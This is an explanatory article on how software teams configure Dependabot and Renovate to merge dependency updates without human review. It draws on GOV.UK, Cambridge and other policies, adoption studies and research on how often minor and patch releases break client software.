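# Auto-merged dependency updates as a precedent for code changes that no person reviews

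## How does a dependency update reach production without anyone reading it?

An auto-merged dependency update is a change to a program's third-party packages that is accepted by a rule rather than by a person. Software teams have worked this way since the late 2010s, when bots appeared that detect new package versions and propose changes to adopt them. The best known are Dependabot, owned by the code-hosting company GitHub, and Renovate, from the company Mend. In GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, the Dependabot team's manager says it watches more than 30 million repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). That figure doesn't measure how many of them merge updates without a person. But the practice has lasted long enough to provide evidence about what happens to software when changes go in unread, a question that coding agents (AI systems that write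 and submit code changes) now raise more widely.

### The pieces

In this invented example, a web shop uses a JavaScript package called `parse-dates` to turn typed dates into a standard form. The package is a *dependency*, a package by other people that the shop's own code relies on. If `parse-dates` uses another package called `time-zones`, the shop installs that too, as a *transitive dependency*, although nobody at the shop chose it. Both come from a *registry*, a public download service. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which GitHub runs.

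Version numbers follow *semantic versioning*, a convention that gives each release a three-part number. After 2.3.1, a bug fix is released as 2.3.2 (a patch release), a new feature as 2.4.0 (a minor release), and a change that may break existing users' code as 3.0.0 (a major release). Before 1.0.0, any release may contain a breaking change. The publisher picks the number, and npm does not test whether the code matches it.

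The shop lists its direct dependencies in a manifest, usually as version ranges. The entry `^2.3.1` accepts 2.3.1 and any later version below 3.0.0. The *lockfile* determines which version within that range a machine installs. According to *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, it stores the exact tree of direct and transitive packages, with details for each one such as an integrity hash, a fingerprint of the package's content. The shop's manifest would contain `^2.3.1` and its lockfile would contain 2.3.1 and the hash, so two installs a month apart would yield the same code.

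A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a repository, open to checks and comments before it becomes part of the main branch. The pull request that updates `parse-dates` from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 changes only a few lines. It replaces the version number and puts a new hash in the lockfile. It doesn't include the code that changed inside `parse-dates`, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request never sees that code.

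*Continuous integration* (CI) is the automated build and test run that follows each proposed change. It can be thorough or minimal. In *Auto Merge Dependabot Pull Requests*, Zweifel describes a small PHP program that generates a pack of emoji. Its CI installs the dependencies and runs the generator once, and the check passes if the command finishes without an error. A repository's owners can make a check *required*, so that GitHub blocks merging until it passes. A check can meet this requirement without succeeding, because GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the acceptable results as "successful, skipped, or neutral".

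### One update, step by step

The maintainer of `parse-dates` publishes version 2.3.2 to npm. The registry's checks at this point mainly concern who is publishing. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), a response to a run of attacks on the registry, promises stricter authentication, access tokens with narrower powers, and wider use of trusted publishing. In trusted publishing, a project's build system publishes without a long-lived secret that someone could steal. These measures make it harder for an impostor to publish, but none of them involves a person at npm reading the new code. GitHub now also collects malware reports for eight package ecosystems and alerts affected projects through Dependabot, but these alerts describe releases that are already public.

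Next, Dependabot detects that an update is available. GitHub's *Unlocking security updates for transitive dependencies with npm* (2023) distinguishes version updates, which aim for the latest release, from security updates, which make the most conservative change that removes a known vulnerability. By default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*, version updates cover the packages named in the manifest, while security updates also cover vulnerable packages that appear only in the lockfile. For version updates, the bot checks the registry on a schedule. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found that 56.2% of 3,921 Dependabot configurations from popular, active GitHub projects set daily checks. Dependabot now also waits after a release before proposing a version update, a delay that GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* defends. In this step,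 the bot compares version numbers and, for security updates, also consults a list of known flaws, but it doesn't examine the package's code.

Dependabot then opens the pull request. The title and body give the old and new versions, and Mohayeji and colleagues point out two other aids for a reader, the changelog and a "compatibility score", which is the share of other public projects whose CI passed on the same update. In the sample that He and colleagues studied, Dependabot supplied no release notes for 24.8% of its pull requests, and only 3.4% had a known compatibility score. Even a careful reader may therefore have little information about the update without opening the package itself.

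CI now installs 2.3.2 and runs the shop's tests. This is the first time the new code runs with the project. The tests check only what the shop's developers thought to test, and they wrote them without knowing about this release. By the time a person could look at the result, the CI machine has already downloaded the release and very likely executed some of it, so rejecting the update protects the main branch but not that machine. Zweifel recounts that GitHub reduced the exposure in March 2021 by making the credential that Dependabot-triggered jobs receive read-only, so that they could no longer alter the repository.

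If the required checks pass, a merge rule can merge the update in place of a person. Besides the check results, the rule uses facts about the update rather than its code: which bot proposed it, which package it concerns, and whether it is a patch or a major version.

The last step is deployment. Some projects release the main branch automatically after every merge, so `parse-dates` 2.3.2 can reach the web shop's customers within minutes without anyone having read it. Others wait for a person to cut a release, but that person may be thinking about the shop's new features rather than the date parser. One Dependabot update carrying the compromised axios package was merged into the main branch sixteen minutes after it was proposed, according to *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, a post by the security vendor GitGuardian.

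### Switching it on

Renovate has auto-merge built in. A team sets `automerge` to true in its configuration, either for all updates or for those that match a rule, and the bot merges them once the tests pass. Renovate's maintainers tell users to allow about two hours, because the bot merges only one branch per run and first brings that branch up to date with the main one, which triggers the tests again. They generally advise automating the merges that a person would have clicked through anyway, and leaving the setting off where someone wants to read the changelog or the code.

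By default, Renovate opens a pull request and merges it, which sends two notifications and leaves a page that anyone can look up. With the setting `automergeType=branch`, it creates a branch, waits for the tests, and pushes the change directly to the main branch, opening a pull request only if the tests fail. The maintainers recommend considering this setting to reduce noise, and they describe the updates that pass as essentially "silent", since the commit is the only sign of them. A study that counts pull requests will therefore miss the updates that pass this way.

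By default, Renovate does not merge an update until a check has passed. A project with no tests can still auto-merge updates by setting `ignoreTests` to true, although Renovate's maintainers strongly recommend having tests.

Dependabot has no such switch, and users assemble the same behaviour from two general GitHub features. One is GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. The other is GitHub's own auto-merge, which merges a pull request, in the definition of GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, once all required reviews and status checks pass. GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* supplies the parts. In plain pseudocode, a typical rule comes to this:

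```
when a pull request opens:
    if the author is not Dependabot: stop
    update = fetch_metadata(pull_request)
    if update.type is "patch" or "minor":
        approve(pull_request)        # where the project requires a review
        enable_auto_merge(pull_request)

afterwards, on GitHub's side:
    when all required checks and reviews are in:
        merge(pull_request)
```

The official example is narrower, covering only patch updates to one named package. Workflows in actual use tend to be broader. The Ruby programming language has a similar workflow, *Dependabot auto-merge*, whose first line names another project's file as its origin. In *Automatically merging dependabot PRs*, lethain describes setting up a workflow that merges minor and patch updates on about a dozen repositories at work within a few days. Soon afterwards, lethain found that one faulty update had merged because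 a test was missing.

A check does not block a merge unless it is marked as required, and GitHub tells users of the recipe to turn on the setting that makes checks binding. According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, the auto-merge option is available only for pull requests that something is still blocking. This offers some protection, but the block could be a missing review, which a workflow can supply.

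Many projects require one approving review before anything merges, which would normally block auto-merge. But both this rule and the approval itself are weak evidence that a person read a dependency update, because projects can automate the approval or exempt the bot from needing it. GitHub's documentation includes a workflow that approves every Dependabot pull request. Renovate's users can exempt the bot's account from the review requirement, or install the helper apps `renovate-approve` and `renovate-approve-2`, which only approve what Renovate is about to merge. In lethain's workflow, the approval step has no condition on the update type, so major updates are also approved automatically, though they aren't merged automatically.

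### Installs that need no merge

A new version can also arrive without a merge, through an *unpinned install*. Suppose the shop has no lockfile, or its build server ignores the one it has, and the manifest still has `^2.3.1`. Each time the server installs the project's packages, it gets the newest version in that range from npm. If 2.3.2 came out that day, it gets 2.3.2. Nothing in the repository changes, so there is no pull request for CI to test or a reviewer to reject, and no commit records when the new code came in. The same thing happens when a developer installs a command-line tool by name without specifying a version.

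Auto-merge and unpinned installs fail differently, although people often blame them together when a bad release spreads. With auto-merge, a release has to pass a test run and satisfy a written rule before it reaches the main branch, and the merge leaves a commit that someone can find and revert. An unpinned install has none of these safeguards. A project that moves from unpinned installs to a lockfile with auto-merge therefore gains a checkpoint, even though a bot now merges code that nobody reads.

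Renovate's "lock file maintenance" leaves the manifest unchanged and rebuilds the whole lockfile from the newest versions that the version ranges allow. The result then goes through the tests like any other update. Renovate's maintainers call it probably the lowest-risk update to merge automatically. That makes sense for breakage, since the ranges normally exclude major versions. It is less reassuring about malicious code, because one update can bring in new releases of many transitive packages at once, and a range can't screen out a malicious patch release.

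### GitHub's refusal

Auto-merge was once part of Dependabot. The bot's first merged pull request dates from April 2017, and GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* reports the millionth about two years later. The Dependabot team joined GitHub in May 2019. The original app, by then called Dependabot Preview, could merge its own pull requests without a developer's involvement. Arko (2022), in *Automatic Dependabot merges*, recalls that ticking a checkbox on a web dashboard made the bot merge each update as soon as the tests passed. Users could also set finer rules with `automerged_updates`, a setting that a third-party configuration file on Code Climate still cites as the source of its syntax.

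GitHub released a general auto-merge feature, for pull requests by anyone, as a beta in December 2020 (*Pull request auto-merge public beta*) and to all users in February 2021 (*Pull request auto-merge is now generally available*). But it declined to include auto-merge in its own bot, Dependabot. GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!*, dated 29 April 2021, gave customers until 3 August to move to the version built into GitHub and listed the features that would be dropped. It said auto-merge "will not be supported for the foreseeable future" because GitHub always recommends verifying dependencies before merging them. It then pointed users who had vetted their dependencies, or who used only internal ones, to third-party apps and GitHub Actions.

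A more specific reason comes second-hand from He and colleagues, who write that GitHub refused because auto-merge would let malicious dependencies spread beyond the supervision of project maintainers. They cite a comment on issue 1973 in dependabot-core, Dependabot's public code repository. The April announcement does not mention malicious packages. The two reasons are compatible, but the second concerns the whole ecosystem more than any single project. If a great many repositories take each release within an hour, a malicious one will reach most of its victims before anybody has cause to look at it. An auto-merge checkbox in the most visible update bot on GitHub would make that more likely, even if ticking it made sense for an individual team.

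Some users disputed GitHub's worry. One developer in the survey by He and colleagues granted that auto-merge might be somewhat dangerous, but called it "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". If people merge on a green check without reading, requiring their click adds delay and very little scrutiny. He and colleagues side with the users, arguing that registries should vet new releases because individual developers usually lack the time and expertise. Reliable vetting by registries would address GitHub's worry, but the measures npm announced in 2025 mostly concern who may publish and do not yet provide it.

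The refusal removed the checkbox, but projects kept merging updates automatically. Mergify, which sells pull request automation, published *Replacing Dependabot Preview auto-merge feature* with ready-made rules, including one that approves the bot's pull requests where a project requires a review. Another replacement, *Dependabot Pull Request Action*, was built because the feature was lost, according to its description on npm. Rebuilding the feature took some effort. The read-only credential introduced in March 2021 broke Zweifel's first attempt, and Arko reports spending several days copying from blog posts and debugging configuration files to restore what had been one click. GitHub has since published its own recipe, in which the workflow file requests write permission.

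He and colleagues studied Dependabot pull requests from 1,823 projects, collected up to February 2022, and found that third-party auto-merge tools had merged 8.17% of them. The sample leans towards keen users, since each project needed at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests and ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), so the share across all of GitHub could be quite different. Of the 84 survey respondents whose requests the researchers could categorize, 19 asked for auto-merge. Only 27 of the 206 projects that dropped Dependabot documented why; 3 cited the missing auto-merge feature and 9 cited notification fatigue. Of the 206, 122 moved to Renovate, the most common replacement, which has an auto-merge setting.

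In January 2026, GitHub further separated merging from Dependabot by retiring the comment commands that let a person tell the bot to merge a pull request, and directed users to the platform's general merge features instead (GitHub, 2026). Dependabot now proposes updates, and GitHub merges them under whatever rule the repository's owners have written.

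## Which updates have teams merged without review?

Repository owners mostly base auto-merge rules on the kind of update. They may let a bug fix to a testing tool merge unread but have a developer review a new major version of a web framework. Usually they want to reduce the review workload. In early 2023 GOV.UK, the British government's website, surveyed its developers, and a quarter of those who answered said they struggled with the number of Dependabot pull requests they had to review. The proposal that followed, *Allow auto-merging of 'internal' Dependabot PRs*, estimates the review time for a single in-house package of page components. Between October 2022 and January 2023 the package had 18 patch and minor releases, and 32 applications used it, resulting in 576 pull requests. At a minute each, checking them would take almost ten hours.

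### What the rules let through

Patch and minor releases are the broadest class of updates that teams have merged without review. Renovate's maintainers note that these releases should contain no breaking changes if publishers follow semantic versioning, but publishers sometimes don't. Cancer Research UK describes a workflow that merges minor and patch updates once the required checks pass, and warns its engineers that breakage is more likely where the bot hasn't opened an update for each minor version. In that case, one "minor" update can include the changes from several releases. GOV.UK's developers noted that, for the packages they publish themselves, whoever picks the version number now also decides whether the code rolls out automatically.

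Many teams also trust updates to tools that only developers use. Renovate's maintainers advise merging new versions of these tools if they pass the project's checks. Their examples are Jest and Mocha, which run tests, and ESLint, which checks source code for likely mistakes. The advice is sensible as far as breakage goes, because CI runs a test tool in much the same way as developers do, and a broken tool usually stops a build without affecting customers.

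Development tools also produce a lot of the noise. In He and colleagues' data, the five packages with the most Dependabot pull requests were all npm packages used mainly for development, and together they accounted for about 14% of the total. Noise was also a concern at openapi-typescript, a project that generates TypeScript code from descriptions of web services. There, gzm0 (2025) proposed merging lockfile updates and non-major updates to development tools directly from a branch, without a pull request.

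The label "development-only" can mislead, however. One of those five packages is webpack, which assembles the files that a website sends to its visitors, so a fault in webpack can reach those visitors. Development tools also run on developers' laptops and CI servers, where they can often read passwords and access tokens. In *RFC*, a team's discussion thread about auto-merging Dependabot's pull requests, one participant suggested starting with development dependencies because they carried much less risk, but put a question mark after the claim. The doubt was reasonable because, although a broken linter does little harm, a malicious one can do as much as any other package.

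Lockfile refreshes and *digest pins* appear in even cautious automerge policies. Renovate's maintainers consider lockfile refreshes probably the safest updates to automate. A project that uses a ready-made software image usually refers to it by a label such as `14.17.4`, which the publisher can later attach to different content. A digest is a hash of the exact content, so it always refers to the same content. Renovate's *Use Cases* recommends letting the bot handle digests because looking up 64-character strings by hand is impractical at scale.

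Adding a digest to a label freezes the content that the project already uses, so a reviewer would seem to have little reason to object. Replacing an old digest with a new one is a bigger change because it brings in whatever content the publisher has since assigned to the label, and there is no version number to suggest how much is different. Renovate has a built-in setting that merges these replacements if the tests pass.

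*Dependabot with auto-merge*, from Nais, a Norwegian platform for running applications, includes a sample workflow that merges all patch and minor updates. It leaves major updates to a person, except for updates to GitHub Actions, which it also merges. Actions are reusable CI steps that a project calls from its build scripts. Nais doesn't explain the exception, but the likely reason is that a broken action tends to fail the build immediately. However, the accompanying setup script requires only one check, called `test`, and no review. If a project uses an action only when it deploys, that check won't run the action, and a new major version could merge before anyone has tried it.

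The case for auto-merge is strongest for in-house packages, because someone has normally reviewed the change already. At GOV.UK, only employees of the Government Digital Service can merge code into a repository, and a second developer has to review each change. When a bot then updates the page-components package in 32 applications, reviewing the same release another 32 times would add little. GOV.UK's developers also considered an attacker with enough access to switch off the review rule, but reasoned that such a person could put malicious code directly into an application instead of going through a package.

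Renovate's maintainers add the practical reason that a company does best to keep its own packages current and consistent across its repositories. For their documentation site, for example, they edit the text in Renovate's main repository, and the bot updates a link to it in a second repository. If the tests pass, the bot merges the update and a workflow publishes the site. The maintainers no longer receive a pull request.

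GOV.UK had trouble keeping external code out of the updates it merged without review. Updating an in-house Ruby package usually brings in newer versions of the external packages it depends on, because Bundler, Ruby's dependency manager, normally updates them too. The team first decided, in *Do not merge subdependencies*, to leave such pull requests to people unless every package involved was on an approved list. Only one pull request met that condition in three months. The team dropped the rule in November 2023, and *Ignore subdependencies* (2023) calls the result a "small but acceptable attack vector". According to the original proposal, GOV.UK's developers would already have assessed an external package before building it into an in-house one. This is only partly reassuring, since Bundler can select a newer version than the one they assessed.

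The argument for merging security fixes without review is that a known flaw stays open until someone merges the fix. GOV.UK's manual, *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to apply updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. People can be slow to merge these fixes even when they mean to hurry. In the survey by He and colleagues, 73% of respondents agreed that they prioritized updates for vulnerable packages. Yet ordinary updates took a mean of 1.76 days to merge, while security updates took 3.45 days in projects that had Dependabot's version updates configured and 8.15 days in projects that didn't.

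Policies differ more on security updates than on the other classes. GOV.UK's 2023 proposal excluded external packages from auto-merging, even when the update fixed a security flaw, because a malicious release could otherwise go straight into production. The Ministry of Justice's draft *Dependabot guidelines* call for merging a security patch as soon as CI passes, but have a person look at the changes first.

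### What still waits for a person

Most policies exclude major releases from auto-merging. GOV.UK's developers worried mainly that tests would pass when they shouldn't, since a major upgrade can require configuration that no unit test covers. They gave the example of Rails, a Ruby web framework, which takes manual steps to upgrade even if CI succeeds. They also thought developers should know when their application moves to a new major version. Excluding major releases is a convention, since Renovate has a ready-made setting that merges all updates, including major releases, if the tests pass.

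Versions below 1.0 are easier to overlook, although any of their releases may include breaking changes. Renovate's sample rule for minor and patch updates skips packages whose current version begins with 0. The Nais workflow checks only whether an update is major, so it would merge a move from 0.4 to 0.5, even though that could break the software as badly as a major update.

Core frameworks may get tighter limits than other packages. GOV.UK's in-house tool, *govuk-dependabot-merger*, approves and merges updates under rules that a repository's owners can set for each package. Its sample configuration limits Rails to patch releases, blocks one in-house package from merging automatically, and allows one external testing tool. In repositories that opt in, the tool auto-merges only updates to in-house packages by default, so the Rails limit has an effect only where a team has also allowed external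 updates.

### How the policies differ

Teams disagree about whether auto-merge is safer close to production or far from it. GOV.UK's 2023 proposal restricted it to applications that deploy automatically after each merge. The developers gave two reasons. First, such applications should have tests covering more than 95% of their code, although nobody enforces that figure. Second, a fault is noticed quickly when the update goes live on its own, whereas an update that sits undeployed in the main branch may cause problems weeks later, when it is deployed along with other changes.

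GitLab's *chore: enable renovate automerge* lets Renovate merge dependency updates into `runwayctl`, a tool in GitLab's deployment platform, Runway, if the build pipeline succeeds. The Runway team considered this acceptable because nothing changes in production until the projects that use the tool move to its new version, and a test project gets that version first. This is a useful second barrier, but it is only another test run if those projects also merge the new version without review. To them, `runwayctl` is an in-house package, and teams are most willing to merge updates to such packages unread.

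| Policy | Merges automatically | Leaves to a person | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK: *govuk-dependabot-merger* | In-house packages; external packages if the team switches them on; patch and minor releases in the sample configuration | External packages by default, and any package that the team excludes | Repository has opted in; CI passes; no weekends or bank holidays |
| University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*, "gentle" level | Digest pinning, lockfile refreshes, patch releases | Minor and major releases | CI passes; Monday to Friday, during the working day |
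| The same guide, "moderate" level | Everything in "gentle", plus minor releases | Major releases | As above; the default since 10 August 2026 |
| Nais | Patch and minor releases; all GitHub Actions updates | Major releases of anything else | Required check passes |
| GitLab, for `runwayctl` | Dependency updates | Updates that fail the pipeline | A later version bump before production |
| gzm0, for openapi-typescript | Lockfile updates; non-major development tools | Other updates | Merges from a branch, without a pull request |
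| Ministry of Justice (draft) | Nothing | Everything, with the most scrutiny for major releases | CI passes; security fixes go first |

Cambridge's DevOps staff tell users to choose between the two levels by their confidence in their CI, not by the update types each level covers, because those may change. A project with low confidence should take "gentle", and one with moderate confidence should take "moderate". This criterion better reflects what a team relies on when it merges a patch release unread. The release isn't safe in itself, but the team believes its tests would probably catch a problem.

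Since the default changed on 10 August 2026, Cambridge projects that use the shared configuration have had their patch and minor updates merged automatically unless they opt out. To opt out, a project adds a "disabled" setting, and the guide asks for a written explanation alongside it. The guide's example is a manually deployed project with minimal tests and no staging environment. GOV.UK repositories still have to opt in, although the GOV.UK manual now says teams should use auto-merging whenever possible.

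Cambridge's shared configuration also groups non-major updates into a single merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) and keeps major ones separate, according to the university's *Keeping dependencies fresh with renovatebot*. Grouping reduces the number of merges, but one automatic merge may change many packages at once, and if something breaks, a developer has to work out which update caused it.

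The University of Cambridge requires someone other than the author to approve a merge, and for updates opened by the Renovate bot, a second bot gives that approval. The university's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* describes the second bot as a "basic reviewer". It approves a merge request if Renovate both opened it and set it to merge automatically. It doesn't read the code. A person can cancel the merge before the second bot acts, and the approval lapses if anyone pushes further changes. The staff consider this no scarier than clicking GitLab's auto-merge button, which their teams often do.

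Several teams also restrict when a bot can merge. GOV.UK's developers imagined a faulty package being released at 5pm on a Friday and reaching the applications after most people had gone home. They proposed merging at around 9:30am on weekdays, with an automatic check against the government's list of bank holidays. Cambridge gives a similar reason, that someone should be around to revert the change. In the *RFC* thread, one participant proposed 11am to 4pm from Monday to Thursday, and another wanted a sign that people were present, such as a "Good morning" thread in the team chat. These limits shorten the time before someone can undo a bad update, but they don't make it less likely to merge.

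### How common the practice is

Written policies show which updates may merge without review, but not how many do. The study by He and colleagues has one of the larger counts. They started with a public dataset of GitHub projects from March 2021 and kept those with a minimum number of stars and merged updates, regular recent commits, and a history of configuring Dependabot's version updates. That left 1,823 projects, with 502,752 ordinary Dependabot pull requests and 37,313 that fixed known vulnerabilities. The researchers also emailed 1,226 developers from these projects, and 131 replied. The respondents knew the bot well, with a median of 410 recorded interactions. Almost two-thirds of the pull requests updated npm packages, so the results describe JavaScript projects better than any others.

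The 8.17% that third-party automation merged seems to be a share of all pull requests, including the roughly 30% that never merged. As a share of merged updates, it is about 12%, a minority even among active projects that used the bot heavily.

The other merges may not have involved much reading either. Projects merged 70.13% of the ordinary updates, with a median time of 0.18 days (about four hours) from opening to merging. He and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin in which projects merged only 32% of updates from an earlier bot, Greenkeeper. The four hours include waiting as well as reading, and automatic merges lower the median, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on an update, but it does suggest that long investigations were not the norm.

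Almost 85% of survey respondents agreed that they respond quickly to a Dependabot pull request if it can be safely merged, and 65.2% agreed strongly. He et al. interpret this as a habit of merging updates that pass the tests and handling the rest by hand. The survey statement didn't mention tests, so this interpretation goes a little beyond the answers, but the written comments support it. One developer wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". Others didn't trust the bot to change their code at all, so they used it only for notifications and made every update themselves.

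In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) counted repositories instead of pull requests. They started from the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars and kept 1,462 that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. They then looked for Dependabot pull requests between July 2025 and April 2026 on which a person or an automated process had enabled GitHub's own auto-merge. They found at least one in 20.0% of the 135 repositories that had set a waiting period for new releases, and in 13.4% of the 1,327 that hadn't. The overall rate was about 14%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

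Tanaka and colleagues call their measure a lower bound on automated merging because it misses updates merged solely by a third-party app or workflow. The measure could also overstate unread merging in some repositories, because a single pull request is enough to count a repository and a developer can read an update before enabling auto-merge on it. The 14% and the 8.17% can't be combined or read as a trend, since one is a share of repositories and the other a share of updates.

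Both studies also count only Dependabot's pull requests, so they miss everything that Renovate merges. Tanaka and colleagues checked 9,165 popular repositories for a Dependabot configuration and found none in 7,636 of them. Some of those will use Renovate and others no bot, but the study doesn't separate them.

Private company code remains largely unmeasured, since both datasets come from popular public repositories on GitHub. A company may be more cautious than an open-source project because it could lose paying customers, or less cautious because it has staff on call to reverse a bad merge. Guides such as Cambridge's show that organisations turn on auto-merging for many projects at once, but they don't include how many updates are merged this way.

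## How often does an update labelled safe break the software that takes it?

A rule that merges minor and patch updates without review relies on publishers to number their releases correctly, and they often don't. In a study of almost 120,000 Java library upgrades, about a fifth of the minor and patch releases contained a change that could break someone's code. The risk to any one project was lower, about 5% for a patch release and 8% for a minor one, because most projects never used the part that had changed. These figures leave out changes in behaviour, which are harder to detect.

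### Breaking releases in Java

In an influential early study published in 2017, Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser took a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central, the main registry for Java, and compared the interface of each release with that of the release before it. A library's interface is the set of functions and other named parts that outside code can use, so removing a function from it is a breaking change. They found breaking changes in 35.7% of minor releases, about the same share as for major releases (35.9%), and in 23.8% of patch releases.

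Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the work with a more accurate tool and counted only libraries that at least one outside project used, which were 17% of the packages in the snapshot. Among these, 72.7% of major releases were breaking, compared with 50.1% of minor releases and 24.2% of patches. The version number therefore helped predict whether a release was breaking, although half the minor releases violated the convention.

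The same researchers then analysed 119,879 upgrades from a snapshot seven years newer, and estimated how many client projects (projects that use the library) would break if they moved to the next release:

| Type of release | Releases with a breaking change | Client projects that would break |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Any release before 1.0 | 26.7% | 16.8% |

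Ochoa and colleagues found that 20.1% of minor and patch releases were breaking. The yearly share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018, when the data end. They conclude that publishers largely follow semantic versioning, because 83.4% of all upgrades complied with it, but that total includes major and pre-1.0 releases, which are allowed to contain breaking changes.

The last column of the table is more useful for judging an auto-merge rule. A major release would break 11.7% of client projects and a patch 5.0%, so a team that excludes major releases avoids the riskier updates but keeps a good part of the risk. Releases before 1.0 would break more projects than major ones, which supports auto-merge rules that skip pre-1.0 packages as well as major updates.

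### Why fewer users break than releases

An invented package, `parse-dates`, shows how the two columns can differ so much. Suppose it has 100 client projects and publishes ten minor releases in a year. Two releases each remove a function, one for Roman numerals and one for the Japanese calendar, and six projects call each function. So 20% of the releases are breaking. But if every project takes every release, there are 1,000 updates, and only 12 of them, or 1.2%, break something.

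Ochoa and colleagues found the same pattern on a large scale. Most breaking changes affected code that no client project used, perhaps because publishers are more willing to alter parts that few people depend on. A project that did use an altered part was very likely to break. For the client figures, they drew random samples of more than 10,000 client projects for each type of release and searched their compiled code for uses of the altered parts. When the search tool couldn't determine whether a use would fail, it counted a break, so the estimates for interface changes are probably a little high.

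The 5.0% is also a rate for one project taking one update, and bots propose many updates. If each patch update had an independent 5% chance of breaking a project, a project that took twenty would have a 64% chance of at least one break (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real updates aren't independent, and a project that calls two functions from a large library faces less risk than one built around that library. Still, a team that auto-merges for a year can expect some of its "safe" updates to be faulty.

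In Go, the measured risk of an update can depend on whether one counts breaking changes or the programs they affect. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that client programs used only 3.1% of the breaking changes in non-major upgrades, but that those changes affected 33.3% of client programs, which the study attributes to the large number of dependencies. The second figure is more relevant to a team deciding whether to auto-merge.

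### Running the tests of npm packages

In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) looked for actual failures among npm packages rather than predicting breakage by comparing interfaces. They randomly chose 384 packages that had a test script and a public repository. For each release in which a dependency's version had changed, they restored the code as it stood at the time, deleted the lockfile, installed the dependencies and ran the tests. Testing all 3,230 releases took a month, and they examined every failure by hand.

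Tests or installation failed for 1,276 releases. A change in a dependency caused 450 of these failures, affecting 13.9% of the releases tested and 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%). Another 479 were due to the package's own faults, and 261 to outside services or packages that no longer existed. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of the other 86.

The 13.9% is the share of releases that were broken, not the chance that an update breaks something. A single break can persist through many releases of the affected package, and the 450 broken releases came from only 64 cases. Nine cases in which a dependency changed the type of an object accounted for 213 of the broken releases. The problem looks smaller when measured by dependency, since only 51 of the 1,909 packages that the sample relied on had caused a break, and 47 of those had done so in just one release.

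Patch and minor releases each caused 28 of the 64 cases, pre-release versions caused five, and major releases of indirect dependencies caused three. For npm, then, the data give little support to a rule that trusts patches but not minor updates. However, the study doesn't include how many patch and minor releases the packages took in total, so the breakage rate per update could still differ.

Indirect dependencies caused 57.8% of the cases, perhaps partly because of the study's design. The researchers fixed each direct dependency at the version npm would have chosen on the release date, but without a lockfile, npm could choose much newer versions of the indirect ones. The experiment therefore resembles an unpinned install more than a bot's update to one package. It also resembles a lockfile refresh, so the npm results are a reason to doubt that refreshes are as safe to automate as Renovate's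 maintainers suggest.

In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin report a higher figure of 24% for pull requests that failed their builds, in JavaScript projects using the update bot Greenkeeper. The count doesn't separate major updates from the others, and a build can fail for reasons unrelated to the update, so 24% is too high an estimate for minor and patch updates.

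### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have recently collected breaking updates to test whether coding agents can repair them. Most of these collections can't be used to calculate a breakage rate, because they leave out updates that went smoothly. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) uses 157 Maven updates that stopped a project from compiling, of which 91 were major releases, 63 were minor and 3 were patches. A team that let only patches through would have avoided nearly all of these updates, but letting minor releases through as well would have exposed it to 42% of them.

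*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving a rate. Three coding agents each attempted 307 upgrades that fix known vulnerabilities in 43 open-source repositories. The researchers work mainly at Snyk, a security vendor whose own repair agent did best in the comparison. Of the 189 minor and patch upgrades, 10 (5.3%) broke the build or tests for at least one agent. One of these upgraded Flask, a Python web framework, from version 3.0.3 to 3.1.3.

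That is close to the Maven estimates, but the two measure different things. The agents could repair code that an upgrade had broken, and they sometimes left the vulnerable version in place, which rarely breaks anything. Both lower the count of breaking upgrades, while counting an upgrade as breaking if any of three attempts failed raises it. The result still shows that security fixes, which teams want to merge fastest, can also break projects.

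Nearly all of these studies define a break as a failed build or test, or a mismatch that would stop the program from linking. An auto-merge rule with a thorough required check would stop many such updates before they reached the main branch, so the team would have some repair work but its customers wouldn't receive the broken code. Updates that break something while every check still passes are more dangerous, and studies that detect breakage through failed checks can't count them.

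### Same interface, different behaviour

Suppose `parse-dates` 2.3.1 reads `03/04/2026` as 3 April, and version 2.3.2 reads it as 4 March. The function has the same name, still accepts text and still returns a date, so the web shop's code runs without an error, but customers get the wrong delivery day. Ochoa and colleagues' method would classify this release as compatible, because it compares only interfaces.

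Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, collected 100 such behavioural breaks from real Python and JavaScript projects. In one, a chat-bot plugin that runs polls on where to go for coffee used `_.sample()`, from the utility library lodash, to pick three random venues. In a later version of lodash, the function ignores the number three and returns a single item. JavaScript allows extra arguments, so the call still ran, but the plugin got an empty list of venues. Six tests failed, with error messages that pointed to the test file and didn't mention lodash. This was a major upgrade, so the version number at least indicated that the update might break existing code.

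Minor releases also change behaviour. Venturini and colleagues describe version 2.17.0 of request, an npm package for fetching web pages, which began to return an empty string instead of `undefined` when a response had no body. Any program that checked for `undefined` to detect an empty response would no longer detect one. Changes to existing features, such as this one, caused 25 of the 64 cases of breakage in their study, more than any other type of change.

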